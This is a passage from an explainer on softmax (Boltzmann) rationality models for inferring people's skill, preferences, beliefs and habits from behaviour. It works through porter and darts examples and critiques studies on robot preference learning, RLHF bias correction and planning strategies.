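The bandwidth σ sets how close two paths must be to count as similar. Bobu and colleagues choose the value that makes the observed spread of features most probable. Taken literally, their formula always favours a smaller σ, because each path is perfectly similar to itself and the formula's constant grows without limit as σ shrinks. At σ = 0 every path counts as unique and the method becomes ordinary softmax. A working version therefore has to leave out each path's similarity to itself or set a lower limit on σ.

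To test the rule on people, Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 participants online, 77 of whom passed an attention check. One group chose between equally long routes to the left and right of an obstacle, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 had two extra routes on the right, similar to the original right-hand one. Ordinary softmax predicts that the share going left would fall to 23%, while the new rule predicts no change if the three right-hand routes are treated as duplicates. In the second group, 41% went left.

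The result differed significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%. But the test treated the first group's 47.5% as exact, although it came from only 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups, the result is about 1.8 standard errors from the softmax prediction, just short of the usual threshold for significance. A rule that counted the three similar routes as one and a half would fit at least as well. The experiment is good evidence that people don't treat near-duplicates as fully separate, but it can't show how far they merge them.

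Bobu and colleagues also simulated a robot inferring preferences from behaviour. Inference worked best when the robot assumed whichever rule had generated the behaviour, so this result favours the new rule only if people follow it. They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug, in one task while keeping it away from a laptop. A computer cannot list every possible path, so the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of alternatives. In the laptop task, the inferred preferences varied less from sample to sample under the new rule when the samples contained 100 paths or fewer. With 300 or more there was no clear difference. When the robot pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, ordinary softmax gave more consistent results. These comparisons don't show which rule was more accurate, because the participants' true preferences were unknown and even a method that ignored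 the demonstrations would be perfectly consistent.

### Who decides what is similar?

Each of these remedies requires a judgement about which options are similar, and that can't be determined from the recorded actions alone. The kitting researchers grouped actions by value, nested logit needs a list of nests, path-size logit counts shared links, and Bobu and colleagues' rule depends on features chosen in advance. Two corridors, for example, may be similar because they run side by side, look alike, or both require a key card.

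Travellers also respond differently to different kinds of overlap. In *Modeling Overlap in Multimodal Route Choice*, Hoogendoorn-Lanser and Bovy (2007) studied trips that combine trains with other transport. Routes were less attractive when they overlapped near the traveller's home or destination, but more attractive when they overlapped on the train section. One possible reason is that several routes using the same line give a traveller more ways to continue if something goes wrong. If so, a correction that removed the influence of these useful extra routes would make the model worse.

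For measuring skill, two options are similar if a person who misjudges one is likely to misjudge the other. Which options are similar can therefore depend on the person's skill. Suppose ten wrong doors all lead into the east wing, and each adds a minute. An experienced porter knows that the ward isn't in the east wing and treats all ten doors as one option. A newcomer considers each door separately. If both have β = 2.20, the experienced porter takes the right exit 90% of the time and the newcomer 47%. An observer who counts the wing as one option for everyone will estimate the newcomer's β at about −0.1, and one who counts ten doors for everyone will estimate the experienced porter's at 4.5. Both estimates combine how well people weigh their options with how well they group them.

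An observer can test for similarity by changing the options. Pitis suggests choosing two actions and checking whether the odds between them change when other actions are added or removed. For example, the supervisor could lock five of the six longer corridors for a week. If porters still take the four-minute route as often as before, they were treating the six corridors as one option. If they take it more often, they were treating the corridors as at least partly separate, and the size of the increase shows how many options the six should count as.

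## Separating skill from preferences, beliefs and physical accuracy

A porter who often takes the slower of two exits may be a poor navigator, care little about a lost minute, like the slower exit, wrongly believe that the faster one is closed, or be too unsteady to use it safely. Any of these can lower β. To measure skill on its own, an observer has to estimate the other causes or rule them out by assumption.

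### The scale of values

Choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the values, so doubling every value halves β:

exp(β/2 × 2Q) = exp(βQ)

This is harmless as long as the supervisor uses the same units for everyone, but some people may mind losing a minute more than others do. Suppose two porters are equally reliable at choosing what matters to them, but one minds losing a minute twice as much as the other. Their β values per minute might be 2 and 1. At a junction where the wrong exit adds a minute, the porter who minds more goes the right way 88% of the time and the other 73%. The supervisor would get the same record from two porters who minded equally, one of whom was twice as reliable. A bonus for quick deliveries might help separate the two explanations, because a porter whose β rises when the bonus starts had not been trying as hard as they could.

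One remedy is a measure that doesn't depend on the units. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera (2024), in *Estimating Agent Skill in Continuous Action Domains*, needed one to compare simulated players who chose their actions by different rules. Their rationality percentage is

(average value of the person's choices − average value of random choices) / (best value − average value of random choices)

At the junction where the three options take 4, 5 and 6 minutes, random choice averages 5 minutes and a porter with β = 0.5 averages 4.68, so the porter scores 32%. The score is the same if the times are measured in seconds, but it depends on the task. If the options took 4, 14 and 24 minutes, the same porter would score 99%. The score also doesn't distinguish a careless porter from an indifferent one.

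Another remedy is to calibrate β on a task with a known objective. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, studied robots that infer a person's objective from demonstrations, choices between two paths, and decisions about when to stop the robot. Earlier work often fixed β at 1 for all three types of feedback, although steering a robot well can be much harder than saying which of two paths is better. Ghosal and colleagues instead gave simulated people four known objectives, collected five responses to each, and fitted β to those responses. The robot then used the fitted β to infer an unknown objective from five more responses.

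The simulated people moved around grids of coloured squares. When their responses were very unreliable, using the fitted β gave much better inferences than using β = 1, and about as good as using the true β. Such calibration would also put different people on a common scale, provided that each person cares as much about the assigned objective as about their own.

Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a β does more harm than assuming too low a one. When a porter takes a wrong turn, a supervisor who assumes a high β wrongly becomes almost certain that the trolley is meant for a different ward, and will need a lot of evidence to change their mind.

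Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that a low β is safe when the person never errs, but it fails because it ignores the denominator of the softmax formula. They claim that the true reward is then a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the robot assumes. But if a perfect navigator turns left to save one minute, a false reward under which left saves two minutes makes that turn more probable than the true reward does. The simulations still support the advice to err on the low side, but only for inferring what people want. When the goal is to measure skill, a β that is too low understates the person's skill.

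### When the values come from human judgements

The scale problem is more severe when the values themselves are unknown. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, people compare pairs of answers and a program fits a score r to each answer. The usual model is softmax with two options:

P(first answer preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r₁ − r₂)))

If the developer sets β to 0.5 instead of 1, the fitted scores can double to compensate, and the ranking of the answers stays the same. A single fixed β is therefore almost no evidence of how reliable the people were.

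Letting β differ between comparisons does change the ranking. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, lower it wherever a cognitive bias has probably affected the person's choice. One such bias is the conjunction fallacy. Told about a woman who campaigned against discrimination as a student, most people think it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. A second language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a bias, and the formula

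β = 1/(1 + exp(−k(D₀ − D)))

turns D into a value between 0 and 1. D₀ is the threshold at which β falls to a half, and k sets how sharply it falls. Because D depends on the chosen answer, someone who avoids the fallacy in the bank teller question keeps a high β.

Horter and colleagues simulated annotators who gave the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On about 2,900 test questions, the model trained with varying β gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time. The same model scored 42.4% before this training, and under 2% after training with a fixed β.

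Every fixed β failed, as the scale argument predicts. If three people choose the biased answer and one the correct answer, the biased answer gets the higher score at any fixed β above 0. With varying β, the correct answer gets the higher score only if its β is more than three times that of the biased answer, because the slope of the log-likelihood at equal scores is half the correct answer's β minus three halves of the biased answer's β. The improvement therefore came from the second language model's ability to recognise biases. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the model identified more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four kinds on which it did little better than guessing.

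The biased choices were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with real annotators. β also has a different role here, because it measures how much the developer trusts a particular judgement, and one person's β can vary between questions.

### Estimating preferences and skill together

An observer who doesn't know what a person prefers can estimate preferences and skill at the same time. The observer lists possible combinations of the two, computes the probability of the record under each, and applies Bayes' rule:

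P(θ, β | record) ∝ P(record | θ, β) × P(θ, β)

Here θ stands for the person's preferences. The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability to every combination.

Suppose a porter makes three trips. Each trip has a choice between a direct route and a garden route that takes a minute longer, and an ordinary junction where the wrong exit adds a minute. The porter takes the garden route every time and never goes wrong at the ordinary junction. The supervisor considers two preferences, either no interest in the garden or a liking for it worth two minutes, and two levels of skill. All four combinations are equally likely to begin with. After the three trips, their probabilities are:

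| | β = 0.5 | β = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| No interest in the garden | 2% | 0.1% |
| Garden worth two minutes | 10% | 88% |

The porter is probably a good navigator who likes the garden. A supervisor who had ruled out any interest in the garden would use only the top row, and would be 95% sure that the porter was the weaker navigator. After ten such trips, the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion would be about 15,000 to 1.

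Carreno-Medrano and colleagues tested joint estimation in a 2020 study of simulated people steering a robot across maps. The simulated people had temperatures from 0.01 to 10 (β from 100 down to 0.1). The study ran 300 cases, covering five maps, five runs per map, four sizes for the list of possible preferences, and three levels of skill. The robot saw 20 trips in each case.

The researchers compared the joint estimator with one that assumed the wrong preferences and one that assumed the wrong skill. Assuming the wrong preferences led to larger errors about skill. Assuming the wrong skill had a larger effect, which they measured by computing the value of each position on the map from the inferred preferences and from the true ones, then averaging the difference. This average, which they call regret, was about 100 times larger when the robot assumed the wrong skill than when it estimated skill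 and preferences together.

Some effect of this kind is expected, because a robot that takes a clumsy driver for an expert treats every mistake as a sign of what the driver wants. The factor of 100 probably overstates the risk in practice, because the researchers always gave the robot a skill level from a different group from the driver's, such as low or medium for an expert.

The joint estimator usually identified the right skill group within 5 trips. It needed about 15 trips to estimate the preferences well, but regret was close to zero after about 10, because different preferences can lead to almost the same behaviour. These results are from tests where the true combination was on the robot's list. When it wasn't on the list, regret was about six times larger and the average temperature error tripled. Searching over a continuous range of preferences and temperatures reduced these errors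 but took four times as long.

All these estimators used the maximum-entropy model, so the results support joint estimation but don't show that this model treats unusual strategies more fairly than softmax over Q*.

Joint estimation also brings back the scale problem, because doubling all the preference weights and halving β gives the same predictions. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues prevent this by making each person's weights add up to 1. This gives a definite answer but affects comparisons between people. Suppose one driver cares only about time (weight 1), and another gives half the weight to time and half to avoiding certain areas. Both choose the faster route 90% of the time when the slower one takes one more minute and neither enters such an area. The first driver gets a β of 2.20 and the second a β of 4.39, although they behave identically. When people want different things, someone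 has to decide what counts as caring equally, and this decision affects who appears more skilled.

### Six drivers and one ambiguous record

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also applied their method to six real people. Each person drew rules for a robot on the floor plan of a simulated warehouse, marking roads with a preferred direction and areas to avoid, and then drove the robot to a target by remote control. Because the researchers had only one trip per person, they updated their estimates after every action. They considered 19 sets of preferences and five temperatures, or 95 combinations.

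The table gives their results, with β calculated as one over the average estimated temperature. The weights are for taking a short path, staying out of restricted areas, and using the roads properly.

| User | β | Weights (path, areas, roads) | Path length | Moves against road direction | Changes of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | 3.6 | 0.64, 0.36, 0 | 148 | 3 | 14 |
| 02 | 3.3 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 130 | 15 | 25 |
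| 05 | 1.0 | 0.66, 0, 0.34 | 168 | 36 | 47 |
| 06 | 3.3 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 162 | 23 | 33 |
| 07 | 1.1 | 0.67, 0.06, 0.27 | 132 | 15 | 21 |
| 08 | 1.0 | 0.67, 0, 0.33 | 176 | 40 | 39 |

Users 05 and 08, who had the longest trips and broke the most road rules, also got the lowest β. This is reassuring, but β was estimated from those same trips, so it isn't independent evidence of their skill.

User 07's β of 1.1 is harder to explain. User 02 got a β of 3.3, yet user 07's trip was almost as short, with the same number of moves against the road direction, fewer turns and no entry into a restricted area. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues looked at the full posterior and found two peaks, one for a skilled driver who didn't care about roads and the other for an unskilled driver who didn't care about restricted areas.

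Judging from the published averages, the probability may have been split 19% to the skilled driver and 81% to the unskilled one. If the skilled driver has a temperature of 0.3 and weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the unskilled driver has a temperature of 1 and weights of 2/3, 0 and 1/3, this split would give the published average temperature of 0.87 and average weights of 0.67, 0.06 and 0.27. All the values assumed for the two drivers were on the researchers' list.

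If this is right, the estimate for user 07 is an average over two very different possible drivers. It is not a confident finding of low skill, since there would be about a one in five chance that user 07 was as good as user 02. More trips of the same kind might not settle the question. A trip whose shortest path goes through a restricted area would be a better test, because only the skilled driver in this pair would have a reason to go round it. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues suggest that a future robot could choose such situations itself.

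The method gave roads a weight of zero for users 01 and 06, although both had drawn the roads themselves. User 06 moved against the road direction 23 times and still got a high β. This user may have stopped caring about the roads once the driving began, or may have wanted to follow them and driven badly. An observer who assumed user 06 wanted to follow the drawn rules would have inferred a lower β.

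### Mistaken beliefs

A person may also have ordinary preferences and choose reliably but be wrong about how the task works. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues assume that the person and the robot share a model of the task, so their method has to treat behaviour caused by a false belief as evidence of a preference or of low skill.

Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2015), in *Inferring Learners' Knowledge From Their Actions*, and Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, drop this assumption. They infer what the person believes about the effects of actions. The planner solves the task as it would be if a given belief m were true, and the softmax formula uses the resulting values:

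P(a|s, m, β) ∝ exp(β Qₘ(s,a))

The observer then compares beliefs by how probable they make the person's actions. If someone steering a cart keeps turning the wheel the wrong way, one possible m is the belief that the steering works in reverse. Given this belief, the person's choices may be almost perfect.

Suppose a porter makes 40 two-way choices, and the wrong exit adds a minute each time. Ten of the choices are at a fire door that opens onto the quickest route. The porter goes the other way all ten times, and makes one mistake in the other 30 choices. Judged by the true map, the porter is right 29 times out of 40, which gives a β of 0.97. But suppose the porter believes the fire door is locked and that trying it would waste a minute. Judged by this belief, the porter is right 39 times out of 40, which gives a β of 3.66.

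With each β at its best value, the false belief makes the record about 150 million times as probable as the true map does. Even if the supervisor had considered a thousand equally likely false beliefs, this one would still be much better supported than low skill. The evidence comes from the pattern of mistakes, because an unreliable navigator would be unlikely to make ten of their eleven mistakes at the same door and never go through it.

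A porter who dislikes opening the fire door because it is heavy would produce the same record, so the pattern doesn't rule out a preference. To separate the two explanations, the supervisor could tell the porter that the door is unlocked. A porter who wrongly believed it was locked should start using it, while one who dislikes heavy doors should carry on as before. The difference matters because the first porter needs information, the second may need a lighter door, and neither needs navigation training.

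### Physical accuracy

So far, we have assumed that people carry out the action they choose. In sport and much physical work, a good decision can still have a bad result because the person carries it out inaccurately. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera therefore separate decision skill, which is choosing the right action, from execution skill, which is carrying it out accurately.

Suppose a porter can cross a wet yard in four one-minute stages, or go around it through a covered corridor in six minutes. A clumsy porter has a 10% chance of falling on each stage, and each fall causes a 20-minute delay before the porter carries on. The clumsy porter's expected time to cross the yard is 4 + 4 × 0.1 × 20 = 12 minutes.

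| | Never slips | Slips 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the yard | 4 min | 12 min |
| Cost of the corridor | 6 min | 6 min |
| Probability of choosing the corridor at β = 1 | 12% | 99.8% |

Suppose the clumsy porter takes the corridor all ten times. Under a planner that ignores slips, each choice is a mistake with a value gap of 2, and the best non-negative estimate of β is 0. Under a planner that includes the risk of slipping, all ten choices are correct, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of β is infinite. The yard is the better route only for someone who slips on fewer than one stage in 40.

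Archibald and Nieves-Rivera therefore calculate each action's value for a person with a particular level of accuracy. They represent accuracy by σ, the standard deviation of the person's physical error, so a larger σ means a clumsier person. The person chooses a target t by softmax:

P(t | s, β, σ) ∝ exp(β Q_σ(s,t))

Q_σ averages over where the action might land, and assumes that the person later chooses as well as possible given the same clumsiness. The observer sees only the action x that results, and so has to add up all the targets that could have led to it:

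P(x | s, β, σ) = Σ P(t | s, β, σ) × φ(x; t, σ)

where φ is a bell curve centred on the target. Suppose a dart lands in the 5, which is next to the 20. The player may have aimed at the 20 and missed, or made the poor choice of aiming at the 5. One dart can't settle the matter, but a long series can, because an inaccurate player's darts scatter widely around sensible targets, while an accurate player with poor judgement hits poor targets closely. The method keeps a probability for every combination of β and σ, and updates them all after each throw.

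Archibald and Nieves-Rivera tested the method on simulated players in three versions of darts, with 1,000 throws each. It estimated physical accuracy well even when the players made bad decisions. Methods that assumed good decisions did not estimate it well for these players, because they counted badly chosen targets as bad throws. In two of the three games, a version that stored its beliefs about β and σ separately also failed with players who made bad decisions. A stray dart could come from a bad throw or a badly chosen target, so evidence for one explanation weakens the case for the other, and storing the beliefs separately loses this connection.

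Decision skill was harder to estimate. In a game where the numbers on the board changed places before every throw, the estimates became very inaccurate once σ exceeded about 100 mm on a board with a 170 mm radius. A player that inaccurate gets a similar average score from many targets, so the value gaps are small and the choice of target gives little information about decision skill. The physical error also hides which target the player chose. In a third game, where players had to reduce a score from 201 to zero, the estimates after 1,000 throws were about equally good at all levels of physical accuracy.

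In darts, every throw gives some evidence of the player's accuracy. But the clumsy porter who always takes the corridor never slips, so the supervisor can't tell from the record whether the porter is clumsy with good judgement or sure-footed with poor judgement. To find out, the supervisor would have to watch the porter on some other wet floor.

The method also assumes that people know how accurate they are. A clumsy porter who believes the chance of slipping is only 1% expects the yard to take 4.8 minutes and so prefers it to the corridor. The model, using the true 10%, would count this choice as a 6-minute mistake and lower the estimate of decision skill, even though the porter reasoned soundly from a wrong belief about slipping.

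Two other simplifications are that the error has the same spread in every direction and that accuracy stays constant. *Approximate Estimation of High-dimension Execution Skill for Dynamic Agents in Continuous Domains* (Nieves-Rivera and Archibald, 2024) removes both. A darts player may miss more often above and below the target than to either side, and describing that spread takes three numbers instead of one. A player may also become less accurate during a match as they tire.

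Keeping a probability for every combination of so many numbers would be slow, so the new method uses a particle filter. It starts with many random guesses, each a complete set of accuracy figures and a β. After each action, it increases the weight of the guesses that made the action likely. It periodically replaces poor guesses with slightly changed copies of better ones, so the estimate can follow a person whose skill is changing. The extra flexibility lets more explanations fit the same record, so a short record may leave more doubt about β.

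One simulated player in the 2024 darts study tried to hide its accuracy by choosing targets far from the best one while keeping its average score at a set level. In two of the three games, the joint method estimated this player's accuracy less well than that of the others. The model left out the player's motive, so the method could explain its deliberate choices only as poor decisions or poor throws.

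### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Each of these methods assumes a good deal about the person in order to separate skill from something else. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that no method can avoid such assumptions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's errors and biases. An observer who sees only the behaviour has to infer both.

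For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward, even if it would produce the same behaviour for every other reward. Suppose a porter always goes straight to the ward. The porter may want to get there and be good at finding the way, may want nothing and follow fixed habits, or may want to stay away from the ward and always do the opposite of what would achieve this. All three explanations predict the same turns, so further observations can't separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

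At a single choice, softmax has the same ambiguity:

exp((−β) × (−Q)) = exp(βQ)

Choices alone don't show whether someone reliably picks what they value or has the opposite values and reliably picks what they dislike. Researchers avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive. Almost everyone would make this assumption about people, but their choices can't confirm it.

The obvious reply is that the explanations involving fixed habits or opposite values are absurd, and that a scientist should prefer the simplest theory. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they argue that this doesn't help:

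1. Every explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour.
2. A few extra lines of code turn this description into an absurd explanation, such as a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward.
3. The absurd explanations are therefore among the shortest possible.
4. A reasonable explanation also has to say when the person errs and by how much, which probably makes it longer.

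Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so the explanation with opposite values is about as simple as the reasonable one.

The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's irrationality would need many details of this kind. It would also need judgements about which choices are irrational, and those judgements vary between cultures and even within one person over time. But even if the fourth step is wrong, simplicity can't rule out the explanation with opposite values.

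Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need what they call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, which they take as evidence that people share such assumptions.

Ordinary assumptions can be enough to estimate skill. If the supervisor assumes that the porter wants to reach the ward quickly and that serious errors are rarer than minor ones, twenty junctions are enough for a rough estimate of β. If the supervisor allows for a liking for gardens but keeps the rule about errors, a few trips can show both the liking and the skill, once the scale is fixed. The assumption can also come from an instruction, as when the kitting researchers asked people to use as few actions as possible. In Horter and colleagues' method, it comes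 from the language model that classifies human judgements as biased or unbiased. They acknowledge that this risks paternalism, since the program may override a preference that the person really holds.

Asking people what they want avoids some of this guesswork, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's statements about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. If the supervisor asks about the garden and the porter says that route is no slower, the supervisor still has to decide whether this is a false belief or an excuse for enjoying the walk.

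## Consistent habits and groups of strategies

People tend to repeat their mistakes, but a softmax model treats each error as an independent random draw. For example, a porter may take the slower of two exits every time because of a fire door. In the model, his mistake on Monday raises the predicted chance of the same mistake on Tuesday only by lowering the estimate of β.

This leads to poor predictions. Ten slow exits in a row can push β down to 0 but no further, if β can't be negative, so the model never gives the slower of two exits a probability above 0.5. An observer who ignored the values and simply noticed the habit would do much better. Let q be the probability that the porter takes the slower exit, with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. This distribution has peaks at 0 and 1, so it favours strong habits in either direction. If the porter has taken the slower exit k times out of n, the probability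 of the slower exit next time is

(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)

After ten slow exits out of ten, the habit model gives another slow exit a probability of 10.5/11, or 0.95. It also fits the record better, giving ten slow exits in a row a probability of 18%, compared with 1 in 1,024 under softmax at β = 0. The same calculation applies to the user who always opens the menu instead of using the shortcut.

Habits also make skill estimates look more precise than they are. Suppose a porter passes each of five two-way junctions four times, always takes the same exit at each, and is right at four of them. A softmax model treats these as 20 separate choices, 16 of them correct, which gives a β of 1.39 with a standard error of 0.56. But the porter may have made only five decisions and then repeated them. Four correct decisions out of five give the same β with a standard error of 1.12. The rough 95% interval then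 widens from between 0.3 and 2.5 to between −0.8 and 3.6, which includes random choice (β = 0).

### A prior over whole policies

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, extend the idea of a habit from one exit to a whole task. A policy π gives the probability of each action in every state, so it describes all of a person's habits at once. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential to policies instead of to actions or routes:

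p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the average total reward from following the policy. Before the person acts, better policies are more probable, but worse ones still have some probability. Each action then updates the distribution by Bayes' rule:

p(π | record) ∝ p(π) × π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)

To predict the next action, the observer averages the action's probability under each policy, weighted by this posterior. In an ordinary softmax model with a known β, earlier actions are irrelevant once the observer knows the current state. In this model they still matter, because they are evidence about which policy the person is following.

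The formula also needs a starting weight for each policy, before it accounts for rewards. Laidlaw and Dragan use a Dirichlet distribution in each state, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two actions. Its parameter α controls how consistent the modelled people are. A small α puts most of the weight on policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state, while a large α favours policies that mix actions. For a single repeated choice, as α approaches 0, the model's prediction for the first choice approaches that of softmax, and after that it predicts that the person will always repeat that choice.

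The habit model for the two exits is a special case with α = 0.5 and β = 0. If β is 1 and the slower exit takes a minute longer, the predicted probability of choosing it starts at 38% and still reaches 95% after ten choices of that exit.

Laidlaw and Dragan illustrate the policy model with a person who walks to work by one of three routes. Route A has a reward of 4, route B 5 and route C 1. After the person takes A four days in a row, softmax still predicts B for the fifth day, with a probability of 72%, while the policy model predicts A, with a probability of 73%.

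Both figures follow from β = 1, with α = 1 in the policy model. The policy model's probability for A rises from 35% on the first day to 52%, 62%, 68% and then 73%. Its probability for B is only 46% on the first day, so the same β means different things in the two models. In the policy model, β describes how good a person's habits are likely to be, and α describes how firmly the person follows them.

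A realistic task has far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a list of random numbers and outputs action probabilities. Each list gives a different policy. Training favours both high rewards and variety among the policies. To measure the variety, a second network is trained to distinguish these policies from ones drawn using the starting weights alone. The method needs no recordings of people, but the researchers must know the reward.

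### Predicting players in a simulated kitchen

Laidlaw and Dragan first tested the policy model on simulated people who carried apples around an obstacle. Each person took their usual direction between 50% and 100% of the time. The policy model predicted the most consistent people especially well. It even beat softmax for people who chose a direction at random each time, because softmax allowed for people turning back halfway and none of them did.

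Laidlaw and Dragan then used recordings of real people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The recordings covered three kitchen layouts, and each game lasted about three minutes. They drew 50,000 policies from their distribution, simulated one game with each, and trained a model on these games to predict a player's next action from everything the player had done so far. For comparison, they used behaviour cloning, a form of imitation learning, to train another model on real people's games in the same kitchens.

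The maximum-entropy form of softmax was no more accurate than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy model, which was not trained on any human games, predicted nearly as well as behaviour cloning. Predictions were better with α = 0.2 than with α = 1 in every kitchen, which supports the assumption that players are consistent.

The comparison shows that softmax with β = 10 predicts these players badly, but a lower β might have done somewhat better. Both models used β = 10, which Laidlaw and Dragan chose because simulated players earned almost nothing at lower values. They did not fit β to the real players. Softmax with β = 0 is random guessing, so a fitted β would have done at least as well as guessing on the data used to fit it.

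Most of the players' actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well by predicting that players would stay. When the researchers removed these actions, softmax did better, but still worse than the other two models, and the policy model's accuracy fell slightly below that of behaviour cloning. A version of the policy model with no information about rewards had seemed about as accurate as both the full policy model and behaviour cloning, but it did badly without the stay actions, so knowing what the players wanted to achieve did help to predict what they would do.

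Laidlaw and Dragan also trained robot partners for the game. In all three kitchens, robots trained with the policy model worked better with a simulated human than robots trained with softmax. But robots that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as robots that couldn't. The improvement seems to come from practising with a wider range of partners, not from learning one partner's habits, though Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that policies with memory may just be harder to train.

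Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a simpler change, letting β vary between states. This can represent a porter who is reliable in the main building but gets lost in the basement. But unless β can be negative, the slower of two exits never gets a probability above 0.5, so the model can't represent a firm habit of taking it.

### Finding the strategies people use

With the policy model, researchers start from the task and work out which habits are plausible. They can also start from recordings of many people and look for groups of similar behaviour. This suits a task in which everyone has the same goal but people pursue it in different ways.

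Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2023) studied such a task in *A Computational Process-Tracing Method for Measuring People’s Planning Strategies*. Participants guide a spider through a web along one of six three-step paths and collect the reward at each step. The rewards are hidden, but participants can pay $1 to reveal one by clicking on its location. The first step is worth between −$4 and $4, the second between −$8 and $8, and the third −$48, −$24, $24 or $48 with equal probability. The clicks show what a person considers and in what order, which researchers usually can't observe.

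Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies*, looked for strategies in the clicks of 180 people who had each played about 30 rounds. They represented each strategy i by a softmax policy:

πᵢ(a|s) ∝ exp(wᵢ · f(s,a))

Here f(s,a) is a list of 19 features of a click, and wᵢ is a list of weights that measure how much the strategy favours each feature. For example, someone using a strategy with a large weight on the ends of paths would usually look there first. These weights describe what people tend to do, whether or not it earns them money, so they differ from the action values in Q*.

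To find the weights, the program starts with a guess at the strategies and calculates how well each one explains each sequence of clicks. It then adjusts the weights to fit the sequences that each strategy explains best, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving. Skirzyński and colleagues tried every number of strategies from 1 to 20 and chose among the results using a criterion that penalises extra strategies. A second program described each strategy in words. The team ran the whole procedure ten times and kept the strategies that appeared in at least seven runs.

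A typical result contained five strategies:

- look at the ends of paths until a $48 reward appears
- do the same, but finish one branch before starting another
- look at every path end, one branch at a time
- click at random
- choose a path without clicking

Jain and colleagues had already sorted the same clicks by hand into 79 strategies. Four of the five strategies found automatically matched one of these, a precision of 80%. The fifth was to look at every path end. Skirzyński and colleagues think this is a real strategy without its rule for stopping early.

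The reported accuracy of 67% and recall of 40% cover only the 21 different strategies that the program found across 21 runs, ten of which matched the manual list. The final method kept four of those ten (40%) and correctly rejected ten of the other eleven, so it was right about 14 of the 21 (67%). Measured against all 79 manual strategies, its recall would be only 5%. But the four were mostly common strategies, and together they covered 51% of people's clicks in the manual classification.

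The manual list is also an imperfect standard, because Jain and Lieder worked on both studies and another team might have divided the clicks differently. Skirzyński and colleagues suspect that the manual analysis put many examples of the branch-by-branch strategy into a more general category. The automatic method took about 20 days of work instead of 120.

### Good strategies and reliable people

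Once researchers have identified a person's strategy, they can assess its quality and the person's reliability separately. Quality is the average reward the strategy earns when carried out without slips, and reliability is how closely the person's actions follow it. Plain softmax combines both in one parameter, β.

Skirzyński and colleagues report how often people used each strategy and how well it fitted their clicks. The rules of the game also determine what each strategy earns. If a person clicks on path ends until a $48 appears, the chance of finding one among the six is 82%. The best path end found is worth $42.97 on average, and the search takes 3.29 clicks, which leaves $39.68. The same calculation for other strategies gives these averages:

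| Strategy | Clicks | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Look at path ends until a $48 appears | 3.29 | $39.68 |
| Look at all six path ends | 6 | $36.97 |
| Choose without looking | 0 | $0 |
| Look at all three first steps | 3 | −$0.38 |

The best possible strategy earns an average of $39.97, so stopping at the first $48 is nearly optimal. Looking at all three first steps is worse than not looking at all, because the clicks cost more than the information is worth. A person who does this every round is very consistent but loses money on average. Someone who uses the best strategy in the table, but forgets in a fifth of rounds and picks a path at random, still earns about $32. The first person needs to learn a better strategy, while the second already has a good one and needs to use it more consistently.

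Jain and colleagues' method can separate the two for individuals. For each participant, it estimates which of the 79 strategies they used in each round. It assumes that people use one strategy throughout a round, and that between rounds they are more likely to keep it than to switch to any particular other one. It also estimates a temperature, which measures how closely the person's clicks followed the strategies. This temperature describes noise around the strategy's own preferences, whereas the usual 1/β describes noise around the task's action values. A low temperature therefore doesn't show that the strategy is good.

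People also switched strategies often. Jain and colleagues found that 55% of participants searched for the best path end at least once, but these participants used that strategy in only 63% of rounds. A person's average earnings therefore depend on how often they choose a good strategy and how well they carry it out.

Laidlaw and Dragan's model allows a similar distinction. An observer could calculate J(π) for the policies that best explain a person's record, and separately check how often those policies repeat the same action in the same state. A porter who takes the slower exit 95% of the time has a worse habit, but follows it more reliably, than a porter who takes the faster exit 70% of the time.

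### Multi-step routines

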